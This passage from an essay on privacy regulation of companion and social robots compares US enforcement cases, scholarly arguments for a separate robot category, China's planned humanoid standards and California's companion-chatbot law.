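The FTC cannot seek penalties for a first violation in most cases under Section 5, but it can under COPPA. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over claims that included keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa speakers indefinitely. Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit* describes one of the largest COPPA recoveries ever, although such deals are not final until a court approves them. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reports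 that in September a federal judge refused to approve a settlement that would have vacated an earlier order against TikTok.

The FTC can also investigate before it accuses anyone. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it demand information from companies for a study, and it used this power in September 2025 to examine how AI chatbots affect the mental health of children and teenagers (Alston & Bird, 2025). It could study companion robots the same way. But a study only produces information, and a company can keep selling its product in the meantime.

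The remedies have improved since Hartzog wrote. The FTC required Ring to delete algorithms derived from videos the company should not have reviewed. The FTC had imposed a similar requirement in 2021 on Everalbum, a photo app that trained face recognition on its users' pictures. A robot maker that may have to destroy a model has a reason to ask for consent before training it.

Private lawsuits add some deterrence. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before collecting a face scan or voiceprint, and sets damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. Since 2024, a company's repeated scans of the same person have counted as one violation. The litigator on Mondaq reports that in May 2026 a group of journalists, podcasters and voice actors filed nine class actions under the Act against Adobe, Google, Amazon and other companies over voiceprints. The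 litigator expects the same reasoning to extend to home robots that scan faces.

None of this requires approval before sale, or even an impact assessment like the GDPR's. The nearest American equivalent is the privacy program that the FTC imposes on companies it has already taken action against.

### The Roomba images

The record so far consists mostly of vacuums and toys. In 2020, test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum captured images in testers' homes and sent them to the company's servers. iRobot then sent images to Scale AI, which hires workers to label data for training AI. Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* reports that data labelers in Venezuela posted some of them in Facebook and Discord groups. Reporters obtained 15 of the images and published the story in December 2022. One image showed a woman on the toilet, and another showed a child.

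iRobot replied that the people in the images were paid data collectors and employees who had signed consent agreements, not customers. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) examined those agreements. Testers acknowledged that the robot would capture video and that iRobot could use it for machine learning. The agreements that testers shared never stated explicitly that other people would look at the images. iRobot's spokesperson said that tests meant for labeling had specific terms of their own. The company also promised to vet its contractors and bind them to strict confidentiality.

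Section 5 plausibly applies here. The FTC could have called iRobot's failure to mention human viewers a deceptive omission, since several testers said they were shocked that people had viewed the images. iRobot could have answered that people who agree to machine learning should expect some human review, and at least one tester, who works in IT, thought the company had disclosed the collection responsibly. Even he objected that a contractor could export the images. A claim that iRobot's control of access to the images was unfair would closely resemble the later case against Ring.

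But no regulator has announced an action against iRobot over the images. The company ended its contract with Scale AI and said it had notified the people shown in the 15 images. The FTC knew the company well, because it had been examining Amazon's plan to buy iRobot since September 2022, as Fortune reported. FTC investigations are usually confidential, so the agency may have looked into the images and decided against a case. Either way, the testers got nothing from consumer protection law, which Hartzog considers adequate. The agreement shows the difference a statute can make, because it included a notice for participants outside the United States that their data might go to countries with weaker protection, but no corresponding notice for Americans.

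### Ecovacs

The Chinese company Ecovacs had two separate problems with its Deebot vacuums, one of which concerned its own use of data. In *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI*, Schneier (2024) relayed an Australian news report that the vacuums were taking photos and recording audio in customers' homes to train the company's AI. The privacy policy allowed Ecovacs to use maps, voice recordings, photos and videos for research, and to keep recordings customers had deleted in the app. Ecovacs told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation that these customers had willingly joined a product improvement program. According to the broadcaster, the app did not tell them what data the program would collect.

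The other problem was security. Over a few days in 2024, strangers took control of Deebots in several American cities and shouted racist abuse at the residents through the speakers, according to heise online's *Vulnerability in Evovacs vacuum robots allows remote control by hackers*. They could also see through the cameras. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, a security advisory from the federal cybersecurity agency, later described further flaws, including one that let an attacker work out the key to some models' Wi-Fi link from the vacuum's serial number.

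Both problems fall within the FTC's existing theories. A delete button that doesn't delete is a clear case of deception, even if the privacy policy admits it. TRENDnet, the agency's first case about a connected device, is a close precedent on security. Intruders had gained access to baby monitors that the company had promised were secure. California has also required reasonable security features in connected devices since 2020. Yet there is no public record of an American privacy or security case against Ecovacs. CISA's advisory lists the software versions that fix the flaws, but it does not penalize anyone or compensate the people who heard the abuse.

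A defender of general law can point out that a separate statute on social robots would not have helped either, because a Deebot is not a social robot. The incidents show that enforcement is weak, and it would also be weak for a new legal category with the same enforcer and budget.

### Apitor and the state attorneys general

The clearest enforcement action against a robot company was against Apitor, a Chinese maker of robot toys for children aged 6 to 14. According to the FTC, children programmed and controlled the toys through a free phone app, and Android users had to turn on location sharing to use it. The app contained JPush, ready-made software from another Chinese company. JPush sent the children's precise location to that company's servers, and the company could use the data for any purpose, including advertising. Apitor did not tell parents or ask for their consent, though its privacy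 policies claimed it complied with COPPA.

The Department of Justice filed the complaint in September 2025, along with a settlement Apitor had accepted. The company must obtain parental consent in future, ensure that outside software in its products complies with COPPA, and delete the data it collected unlawfully unless parents agree to let it keep the data. The settlement set a $500,000 penalty but suspended it because Apitor could not pay.

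The case partly supports Hartzog's position. The FTC acted against a foreign robot maker under a 1998 law without having to decide what a robot is. But the violation happened in a phone app and would have been the same for a connected lamp. The FTC did not have to consider whether children confide in a robot or what its camera captures in their bedrooms. A suspended penalty is also unlikely to deter other toymakers. *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users* (Amir, 2026) reported similar concerns about other companies' toys nine months later. Meanwhile, several states have turned to specific laws on companion chatbots and AI toys.

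State attorneys general may be the more active enforcers, since most states have their own version of Section 5. Texas has been particularly busy. Bloomberg Law's *Samsung, Sony, LG, Chinese Companies Sued in Texas Privacy Cases* (2025) reports that the state sued five television makers in December 2025 for recording people's viewing without their consent. In February 2026 it sued Anzu Robotics, a drone company, under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. According to the National Law Review, Texas alleges that the company failed to tell customers that its drones relied on hardware and software from a firm with purported ties to China.

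Penalties under the Texas statute could be large for makers of companion robots. In a parallel suit against the router company TP-Link, the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, or up to $250,000 if the consumer is 65 or older, according to Bloomberg Government's *TP-Link Sued by Texas in First of Several China Spying Suits*. A company that sells robots mainly to older people would face the higher maximum for most of its customers. But Texas has so far aimed many of these suits at companies with alleged links to China, and an American robot maker with the same data practices may attract less attention.

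## The case for a separate legal category

Better enforcement would not satisfy the scholars who think robots need rules of their own. Their argument goes back to Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, who studied how people react to machines that resemble them. Margot Kaminski, a legal scholar, applied his ideas to the home. Bell and colleagues go further than Kaminski's work and Calo's early papers, and want the law to separate social robots from other connected devices.

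### From three effects to a legal claim

When Calo began writing about privacy and technology, other lawyers in the field mostly discussed what machines do with information. In *People Can Be So Fake* (2009), he added the concern that people may feel watched and judged by a machine with a face or a voice, because they react to it as though a person were present, even when they know better. He feared that if such machines spread, people would have fewer chances to be alone and would become less curious. Calo stressed that encryption and anonymization can't solve this, since people can feel watched even if nobody misuses their data.

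By 2012 he was describing three effects of robots on privacy. First, they increase surveillance because they can reach places that people can't. His examples, in a summary on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, are remote-controlled insects and robots soft enough to squeeze through small openings. Second, robots give outsiders new access to private places such as the home. Third, they have a social meaning, which brings back the worry about feeling watched.

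In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, Calo (2015) turned from privacy to law in general and named three qualities that set robots apart. Embodiment means a robot's software can act on the physical world, and so can injure someone. Emergence means the robot may do useful or harmful things nobody predicted. Social valence means people respond to it more as they would to a living being than to a tool.

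Calo also proposed that a technology is legally "exceptional" if it requires society to change its laws or institutions systematically to preserve or replace the existing balance of values. Railroads arguably qualified, because they helped make negligence the usual measure of liability for accidents, and so did radio, for which Congress created a new agency. Calo thought robots might qualify too, and that the law might need a new kind of legal subject "halfway between person and object". But he had in mind questions such as how a court should compensate someone for the loss of a robot she was attached to, and did not propose a class of products with its own privacy duties.

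Kaminski (2015), in *Robots in the Home*, thought the relevant features of a technology depend on the area of law. For privacy law, she listed four features of home robots:

- they sense and record a great deal, and often share it with other companies
- they move around by themselves
- they have social valence
- they process information in complex and unpredictable ways

Having a body matters less in her account, except when it lets the robot move or makes it seem like company. She connected these features to two harms. Information that people reveal at home can end up in a setting with different norms, and people can misjudge who can see or hear them. She expected household robots to expose inconsistencies in American privacy law, and perhaps to push courts to fix them.

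Bell and colleagues went further on the basis of four characteristics: extensive sensors, conversational AI, a humanlike design that encourages people to disclose more, and the ability to replace many other devices. They make the legal argument in a few paragraphs, without setting out its steps. It can be rebuilt as four premises:

1. Social robots combine sensing, movement and social presence.
2. The combination causes harms that other connected devices do not cause.
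3. General law does not cover those harms.
4. A separate legal category would cover them.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. For instance, even if robots cause new harms, a new category is unnecessary if a small amendment to an existing law would deal with them.

### Three abilities in one machine

According to the roboticists Rueben, Grimm and Smart (2017), movement matters because it lets a robot collect data without anyone's help, and perhaps without anyone's knowledge. A robot vacuum can do this too, so the case for a separate category also depends on social presence. A humanoid like NEO has all three abilities.

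Many social robots don't have all three abilities. Eilik and ElliQ, for example, can't move around the home, but ElliQ's health records and unprompted conversations still raise obvious privacy concerns. A separate legal category that requires all three abilities would leave out ElliQ. Dropping the movement requirement would include it, but the combination of abilities could then no longer justify treating ElliQ differently from a talking speaker with a camera.

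The robot in Bell and colleagues' interviews avoided this problem because it was imaginary. The researchers gave it every major capability they found in the five products they reviewed. They told participants that it was a real company's product, a deception their university's ethics board had approved, and explained the truth afterwards. This was a sensible way to learn what people think of a very capable robot, and products may well converge on that design. But the interviews don't show that social robots in general already combine these abilities.

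### Whether the combination causes new harms

Kaminski wrote that household robots and the Internet of Things raise privacy questions "along the same spectrum", but she added that robots' movement, independent decisions and social meaning would raise "fairly unique privacy questions". A spectrum doesn't rule out a legal line. COPPA, for example, protects children only until they turn thirteen, even though they mature gradually. Proponents of a separate category do, however, have to show that the harm is markedly greater on the robots' side of the line.

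Bell and colleagues' interviews with 19 American adults provide little support for a separate legal category. All the participants already owned a smart-home device and had used a chatbot. Only a few worried about the robot's ability to navigate and map their homes, and the controls participants wanted closely resembled those earlier studies found people want on smart-home devices. One woman did imagine that the robot might combine its abilities to dig through her purse and look at her credit cards.

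The participants may have been too calm about social robots. About half had never heard the term "social robot", and most explained it by reference to products such as Alexa or ChatGPT. People who think of a social robot as a kind of smart speaker will naturally ask for the same controls. The interviews are therefore only weak evidence that social robots pose no distinct harms, though they provide no evidence that such harms exist.

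Bell and colleagues also rely on the claim that humanlike design makes people disclose more. As they note in their literature review, the two studies they cite for this claim concern chatbots. Much of the evidence in *People Can Be So Fake* also came from people using ordinary computers, so it supports concern about talking machines generally. Only experiments that compare a physical robot with a voice or a screen can show what the body adds.

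Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, made a more basic objection in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015). He praised Calo's account but denied that a technology has essential qualities from which lawyers can work out the right rules. He argued that what matters about a technology depends on how people use it, and uses change. He suggested that people in the 1980s might have said the essential characteristic of a cell phone was its ability to make calls away from home. By 2015 phones did so much else that the word "phone" seemed out of date. Legislators could make the same mistake if they define social robots by what worries people in 2026.

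Balkin also doubted that a machine needs a robot body for people to respond to it socially. In the film *Her*, a man falls in love with an operating system, and Balkin noted that people have associated humanity with speech far more than with movement. He expected the boundary between robots and other AI systems to blur. It has largely blurred for conversation, since similar language models now talk to people through phones, speakers and robots.

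Balkin's essay also makes a good point for the other side. He writes that we feel betrayed when a companion robot sends our data to a company, but would never think that a camera and a microphone could betray us. If he is right, the same data practice can hurt people more when they have come to trust the device, and a law concerned only with the data will not fully account for the injury. But the trust comes from the social relationship, not the robot's hardware, so someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year could feel just as betrayed.

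Balkin's argument also leaves open what lawmakers should do in the meantime. They can't wait until people have finished inventing uses for robots, and if a definition becomes outdated, they can amend it. His objection is strongest against a detailed statute that is hard to change.

### The wish to be left alone

*Rethinking Privacy in the Age of Social Robots* (Coggins, 2024), a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology, describes a harm that is more plausibly distinctive to social robots. It argues that privacy includes withdrawal from company, so a guest who won't go home intrudes on his hosts' privacy even if he learns nothing new about them. According to Coggins, robot ethicists tend to overlook such cases because they treat privacy as a matter of who has which information.

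The idea that people need privacy to rest from social life is much older than social robots. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis defended a right "to be let alone" in 1890, partly because they thought modern life had become too intense to endure without some retreat. In the 1960s Alan Westin argued that people get tired of playing social roles, such as the deferential employee, and need time to drop them. Coggins fears that a robot that imitates social behavior will make people resume those roles at home, where they should be able to relax.

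Coggins repeats a story about KISMET, a robot face that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built to imitate human expressions. Graduate students who worked near it late at night put up a curtain to block its gaze, which distracted them. They knew KISMET was a machine. They wanted it to stop behaving as if they were in a conversation, and were not hiding any information from it.

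A human visitor eventually gets tired and can often tell when it is time to leave. Coggins points out that a robot has no need to end a conversation and can't recognize when someone else wants to. The burden may be heavier for autistic people, who often hide the discomfort that social situations cause them. A robot that makes them feel they have company could deprive them of the one place where they don't have to hide it.

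The person whom the robot interrupts may not be its owner, and so may not be free to turn it off. She may be a resident of a care home, or a teenager whose parents like the robot. Even owners may hesitate to turn it off. Coggins cites the psychologist Sherry Turkle, who observed that people feel obliged to attend to robots that seem to need them. One could still object that the interruptions are an annoyance rather than a loss of privacy, since phones interrupt people all day and nobody proposes a separate legal category for them.

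Coggins's argument also gives a reason to consider movement and social presence together. Someone can walk away from a smart speaker that talks to her, and a robot vacuum that follows her into the next room won't start a conversation. If a robot can do both, she loses the simplest way to end a conversation, which is to walk away. This is the most plausible example of a harm that depends on both abilities. However, Coggins's thesis is conceptual and does not measure how often robots intrude in this way or how much people mind.

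### Gaps that robots share with other products

Data protection law does little to protect people from a robot's unwanted company. A manufacturer could comply with the GDPR, store no data, and still sell a robot that interrupts someone whenever she sits down to read. Coggins says the GDPR protects people from invasive data collection, but counts it among the measures that improve only informational privacy. The Machinery Regulation's rule on psychological stress comes closest to addressing such interruptions, but it may not apply to household robots. The critics of general law are therefore largely right on this point.

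Bell and colleagues are less convincing about the gaps in HIPAA, COPPA and FTC enforcement. As they note, HIPAA doesn't cover fitness or mental health apps either. A parent can tell a smart speaker about a child as easily as they can tell a robot, and the FTC is slow to act against all kinds of companies. These gaps are good reasons to reform American privacy law, but they don't make robots exceptional by Calo's test, because the same reforms would be needed without robots.

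Kaminski asks whether the police would need a warrant to obtain what somebody told a friendly robot, and the law has no clear answer. Courts could compare the robot to a false friend, since the police don't need a warrant to hear from a friend who turns informer. They could also compare it to a diary, and the owner might then have a reasonable expectation of privacy, at least if no company stored the contents. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the rule that people lose constitutional protection for records they share with a company, but that case concerned the location of phones. A statute could settle the matter for robots, but people who confide in a chatbot need an answer too, and there is no obvious reason why theirs should be different.

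### What a separate category would add

Bell and colleagues mostly advise designers, drawing partly on what participants wanted. They also call for regulation of the design of children's robots but have not drafted a statute. Coggins also recommends design changes and does not propose a legal category. The table treats their main suggestions as possible legal duties and compares them with the general laws described above.

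| Possible duty | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Light or sound whenever the robot records | Partly new: the GDPR requires notice, but not a signal on the device | New as a general rule |
| Physical cover or off switch for sensors | New | New |
| Review and deletion of stored data | Already exists | Exists in some states, and for parents under COPPA |
| Rooms that the user can close to the robot | New | New |
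| Notice when software infers emotions, and a way to turn it off | Partly new: the AI Act requires notice in some cases | Mostly new |
| Parent's permission each time the robot uses a child's data | Partly new: existing consent rules don't require it for each use | Partly new, for the same reason |
| Limits on humanlike design, or user control over it | Mostly new: the AI Act bans only harmful manipulation | Mostly new: the FTC must show deception or unfairness |
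| Silence until someone presses a button | New | New |

The duties about stored data would add little for Europeans but would give many Americans rights they now lack. The duties that would be new in both Europe and the United States mostly concern the robot's hardware and behavior, which fits the complaint that privacy law concentrates on data. Some are unwise. Parents would soon tire of approving every use of a child's picture, and a robot that stays silent until someone presses a button would be a poor companion for someone who bought it out of loneliness. A rule that lets users choose when the robot may speak first would suit both those who want quiet and those who want company.

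Hardly any of these duties depend on the device being a social robot. A vacuum with a camera should have rooms it can't enter, and a smart speaker could have a physical switch for its microphone. Confining the duties to social robots would exempt other devices in the same home.

Calo (2015) describes a similar problem with drones in *Robot-Sized Gaps in Surveillance Law*. Several states have restricted drone surveillance, but he argues that lawmakers and courts failed to think about robotics more broadly, and so created some gaps in privacy law and left others open. A statute confined to social robots could repeat this mistake on a smaller scale by covering a humanoid robot that cleans but not a wheeled one that does the same job without talking.

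Judges would also have to apply the new category. In *Robots in American Law*, Calo (2016) studied how courts have dealt with robots and found that judges mostly hold poor and increasingly outdated views of them. A precise statute would leave less room for those views than a broad term like "unfair" does, but judges would still have to decide which products it covered. Calo's other proposal, a Federal Robotics Commission, would advise agencies, states and courts, and build up expertise on how social machines affect people. The commission could do this with a vaguer definition of a robot than a law that imposes fines would need.

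There is also a political argument for singling out robots. In a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Calo observes that people can easily picture surveillance by a robot, so robots could start a debate that privacy needs. Voters who have never thought about data brokers may well object to a machine that follows them into the bedroom, and their objections could help a bill pass. China's planned mandatory rules for humanoid robots will give some idea of what a law written specifically for robots looks like. But public alarm about robots could just as well help pass a law that also covers speakers and cameras.

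The duty most plausibly specific to robots would forbid a machine from following someone to continue a conversation she has ended. Even then, legislators would only need to mention two abilities, moving and starting conversations. The main remaining advantage of a separate category is convenience. A maker could find all its duties in one place, and one authority could check a robot before it went on sale, which would address Bell and colleagues' complaint that the FTC acts only after the harm. The United States could benefit much from such checks, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act shows that they don't require a law limited to robots.

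## China's planned mandatory rules for humanoid robots

China is developing the closest thing to a separate legal category for robots. On 2 December 2026, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published plans for nine mandatory national standards on humanoid robots, with comments open until 9 December. One would govern ethical design. 周 and 张 (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua, in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, that this standard responds to the rapid spread of humanoids into home companionship, elderly care, childcare and public services. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, reports that another would cover sensitive personal data. The rest range from electrical safety and chargers to encryption and data logging.

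None of these standards is in force. The ministry is proposing to draft them, and the public is commenting on the plans, not on finished texts. AiSeek's *China’s humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026), a news digest, reports an 18-month drafting cycle for each standard, so the final versions may not appear before the middle of 2028.

Once the rules are final, China's Standardization Law would forbid companies to make, sell or import humanoid robots that don't meet them. A robot maker would have to comply before its first sale, whereas the FTC usually acts after something has gone wrong. Whether anyone would inspect the robot before that sale depends on whether the government also requires certification.

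### Rules already in force

China's general data law is the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. Like the GDPR, it applies whatever device a company uses, and it exempts people who handle data for personal or family affairs. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, an analysis from the law firm Han Kun, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) argue that the law provides a basic framework but no workable guidance for devices that are always present and always sensing. The Civil Code adds a wider notion of privacy, which includes the peace of a person's private life (Article 1032). This notion is close to the wish to be left alone that Coggins describes, but the Code does not specify how manufacturers should build a robot that respects it.

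China also has a feature-based rule, the Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued on 10 April 2026. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms that the measures took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction. The final text, available in Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), excludes customer service, work assistants and educational tools that involve no such interaction.

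It is not entirely clear how far these rules apply to robots. The earlier draft, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025), covered "products or services", but the final version mentions only services. A robot whose replies come from the maker's data center probably provides a service, but if the robot runs everything on its own hardware, the maker could argue that it only sold a product. 段 and colleagues advise companies that one product can fall under several sets of rules at once, and discuss companion toys for children as a typical case.

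The table compares the duties planned for humanoids with these existing rules.

| Planned duty | General data law | Rules on human-like AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | Already required, unless another legal ground applies; separate consent for sensitive data | Separate consent before training models on sensitive data |
| Automatic protection in private settings | No such design duty | No |
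| Encrypted biometric data | Largely: companies must take security measures such as encryption | Encryption of users' interaction data |
| Time limits on storage | Only a general limit: the shortest time necessary | Users can delete their chat history |
| Irreversible erasure at scrapping | Only a general duty on companies to delete data | No |
| Constant disclosure that it is a robot | No | Partly: notice that the user is dealing with AI |
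| Switch for the emotional mode | No | Partly: an easy way to leave the service |
| Confirmation before intimate contact | No | No |
| No inducement to dependence | No | Yes |

### The planned privacy duties

Automatic protection in private settings would add more to existing law than the duties on consent and encryption, which would add the least. The Civil Code already forbids people to enter, film or peer into someone else's home or hotel room without explicit consent (Article 1033), but someone who buys a robot has let it into their home. No existing rule requires the maker to build a robot that stops recording when its owner undresses.

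Such a robot is hard to build because it has to recognize that a setting is private, and a robot that navigates by camera uses the camera to do this. The owner could mark the bathroom as off limits on a map, but a quarrel in the kitchen can be just as private. The drafters will have to decide whether "private" refers to rooms or to what people are doing in them.

The value of the standard's storage rules depends on whether they set specific time limits. Existing law lets a company keep data for the shortest time its purpose requires, but a companion robot is meant to remember its owner for years. A fixed limit, such as 30 days for raw audio, would constrain the maker more than that general principle does.

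Neither Chinese law nor the GDPR has much effect on data that stay in a robot's own memory. Requiring erasure when the robot is scrapped would address this weakness, and a duty to build in a permanent wipe avoids the question of who controls the data. Europe's Cyber Resilience Act will require something similar from December 2027. The Chinese standard should also cover owners who sell a working robot second-hand, since they have not scrapped it.

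Each robot would also carry a unique code that nobody can alter, so that investigators can trace an incident to whoever is responsible. The code also creates a privacy risk, because if sellers register it to a buyer, it becomes a permanent way to link the robot's records to a named person.

### The planned social duties

The services rules already require providers to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and to remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. The planned standard would go further by requiring a humanoid to indicate that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on. A light or a badge could do this without interrupting conversations.

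段 and colleagues expect that people who clearly know they are talking to a machine will be much less likely to become dependent on it. They offer no evidence for this, and Calo's early work on social reactions to machines gives some reason to doubt it. Constant disclosure could also mislead people during teleoperation, because repeated announcements that the robot is a robot obscure the more important fact that a distant worker is looking through its cameras.

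The switch for the emotional mode is a better idea. Under the services rules, a user can leave a conversation, and the provider must not keep talking to hold her there. But if she leaves, she loses everything else the robot does. With a switch, the woman in the earlier example could keep her pill reminder without the affection. The privacy benefit depends on what the switch turns off. If the robot stops sounding sympathetic but its software keeps reading her face for signs of sadness, she gains very little psychological privacy.

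The ban on inducing dependence largely repeats the services rules, which forbid providers to cater excessively to users, make them emotionally dependent and damage their real relationships. Providers may not make replacing human contact a goal of the service or offer minors virtual partners or relatives. This is stricter on paper than Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which requires significant harm.

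Confirmation before intimate contact is the only social duty with no counterpart in either set of existing rules. It protects physical privacy, and it makes sense only for a machine that can touch someone.

### Guidelines and the wider standards program

Two days before MIIT published its plans, the Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethics guidelines for research and development. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), they cover "intelligent robots" of any shape. Robots should carry markers that identify them as robots and must not imitate a human identity in ways that could deceive people. Developers should protect privacy and let humans interrupt the robot or take control. Those who design for children, older people or people with disabilities should also prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation. The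 guidelines overlap with much of the planned ethics standard, but they cannot keep a product off the market, as the standard would.

China's humanoid robot program began as industrial policy and addressed privacy only later. The Beijing government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025) describes standards for perception, planning, motion control and task execution. By February 2026, a national framework also covered safety and ethics, according to TechNode's *China releases first national standard framework for humanoid robots and embodied AI* (2026). In August, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) released a draft system that aims for at least 100 key standards by 2028. The draft defines humanoids by their human-like form and capabilities and calls for standards on unique identifiers, ethical requirements and social-impact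 assessments, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

Some companion robots may already need an outside check under ethics review rules from spring 2026. The rules require experts to re-examine certain high-risk projects, including human-machine systems that strongly affect people's behavior, emotions or health. 段 and colleagues think companion robots could fall directly into this group. The review also applies to software, so this is another Chinese rule that doesn't rely on the category of humanoid robots.

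### Human shape as the legal trigger

The reliance on human shape is the weakest part of the plan, because many humanoids are not social robots. Tang (2026), in *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots*, reports on planned standards for humanoids in appliance factories and in electrical substations, where wheeled robots cannot reach about 30% of the inspection points. A robot that reads gauges in a substation does not need an emotional mode or a switch for one. The drafters could limit the ethics standard to robots that work closely with people, but then whether it applied would depend mostly on the robot's setting and very little on its shape.

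Many social robots are not humanoids. ElliQ sits on a table, Loona is a robotic pet, and the EBO Max rolls on wheels. All three could fall outside the standard while raising several of the same concerns.

段 and colleagues also question whether a body makes emotional manipulation more likely. They think this risk is still most concentrated in text and voice services, because users can project whatever they like onto something they can't see. A body adds physical danger and intrusion into private space. If they are right, the duties about dependence should apply to all companion AI, and the duties about private settings to anything with a camera that moves around a home.

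They do concede that the risks add up as robots become more lifelike, and some products are already very lifelike. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports more than 13,361 advance orders for UBTech's U1, a full-size humanoid series that the company says can recognize over 20 emotions. It is reasonable to require confirmation before intimate contact with a machine like this because of its human shape, but that shape is a poor reason to treat its stored data differently.

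MIIT has also described robots by what they do. MIIT and the Ministry of Civil Affairs' *关于开展智能养老服务机器人结对攻关与场景应用试点工作的通知* set up a pilot from 2025 to 2027 for elder-care robots, covering functions such as emotional companionship, dementia care and help with daily tasks. Developers of robots for home care must test them in at least 200 households for at least six months. A mandatory standard could also describe robots by function, and so cover tabletop companions as well as humanoids.

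### Who drafts and who enforces

According to Stan, the humanoid makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the standards. UBTech in particular has a serious conflict of interest, because it sells emotional companionship and the planned standard would restrict "excessive" emotional companionship. The company told China Daily that its robots are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners", which doesn't rule out other kinds of companionship.

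MIIT's plan for its own humanoid standards committee, *工业和信息化部人形机器人标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, draws members from companies, research institutes and universities. It does not mention consumer groups, or the older people and parents who will live with the robots. This omission is a stronger objection than the involvement of manufacturers, who know which safeguards are feasible and whose experts European standards bodies also rely on heavily. The ministry also has a stake in the industry's growth. In June it launched an initiative to build the capacity to deploy humanoids by the ten thousand.

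Enforcement is untested. An inspector can check whether a switch works or whether a wiped memory can still be read, but no laboratory has a standard test for whether a robot encourages dependence. The services rules have similar problems. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticizes their definitions, the unclear position of the companies they regulate, and the crude way they identify vulnerable people. It proposes separate duties for direct and indirect providers, which would matter for a robot that speaks through another company's language model.

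The fines under the services rules are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of at most 100,000 yuan, or about $15,000 according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). That is less than the price of the cheapest U1, which sells for 119,800 yuan. The fine can double if a violation harms someone's life or health. The authorities can also order the provider to shut the service down, which is a much bigger threat. Serious breaches of the general data law can bring fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover.

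Latham & Watkins thinks the services rules are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad. A mandatory product standard, however, would cover a foreign maker's robots as soon as they were imported.

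## The case for regulating features, not robots

Feature-based rules avoid the main weakness of China's planned standards, which is their reliance on human shape. Legislators worried that people become attached to machines that remember them can regulate every machine that holds a continuing conversation, whether it has legs, wheels or only a screen. Those worried about cameras that move around the home can regulate robot vacuums as well as humanoids.

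Supporters of this view can agree with Bell and colleagues that general law leaves gaps, but still think a robot statute is the wrong way to fill them. Several legislatures have already passed feature-based rules, though few mention robots.

### Companion chatbots in California

The clearest example is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which became law that October. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in natural language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. The definition doesn't require a screen or exclude systems that have a physical body.

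The law excludes some voice-controlled speakers, but the exclusion is too narrow to cover companion robots. To qualify, a product must be a stand-alone device that works as a speaker and voice command interface and acts as a voice-activated assistant. It must also neither sustain a relationship across multiple interactions nor generate outputs likely to elicit an emotional response, and companion robots are designed to do both.

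| Product | Relevant ability | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker that sets timers and plays music | Keeps no memory of earlier conversations | Excluded |
| Speaker with a chatbot that remembers its user | Can sustain a relationship | Probably covered |
| ElliQ | Starts conversations and remembers the user's routines | Almost certainly covered |
| NEO | Chats and recalls earlier conversations, though 1X sells it for housework | Probably covered |
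| Matic's robot vacuum | Obeys spoken commands | Outside the definition |

1X could invoke another exclusion, for bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, but a robot that chats about its owner's day is not used only for chores.

Lawyers disagree about how clear the boundary is. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects continuing uncertainty about general-purpose conversational products, because whether repeated interactions count as "sustained" is a matter of judgment. The law firm ZwillGen takes the exclusions to mean that the duties apply whenever a system can serve a user's social or emotional needs. On that reading, a software update that gave an ordinary smart speaker a memory and a warmer manner could bring it under the law, while a statute on social robots would not cover it.

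The company offering the chatbot must maintain a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to AI and, by default, suggest a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

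These duties protect users' mental health much more than their privacy. The law sets no limit on what a company records, how long it keeps the recordings or whether it trains on them. It may even encourage monitoring, because a company has to detect suicidal statements before it can respond to them. A phone app usually does this by analyzing typed messages, but a robot in a kitchen has to analyze speech, which may include a visitor's. California has shown that a legislature can cover companion robots without defining a robot, but a privacy law on the same model would need different duties.

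### AI toys and federal override

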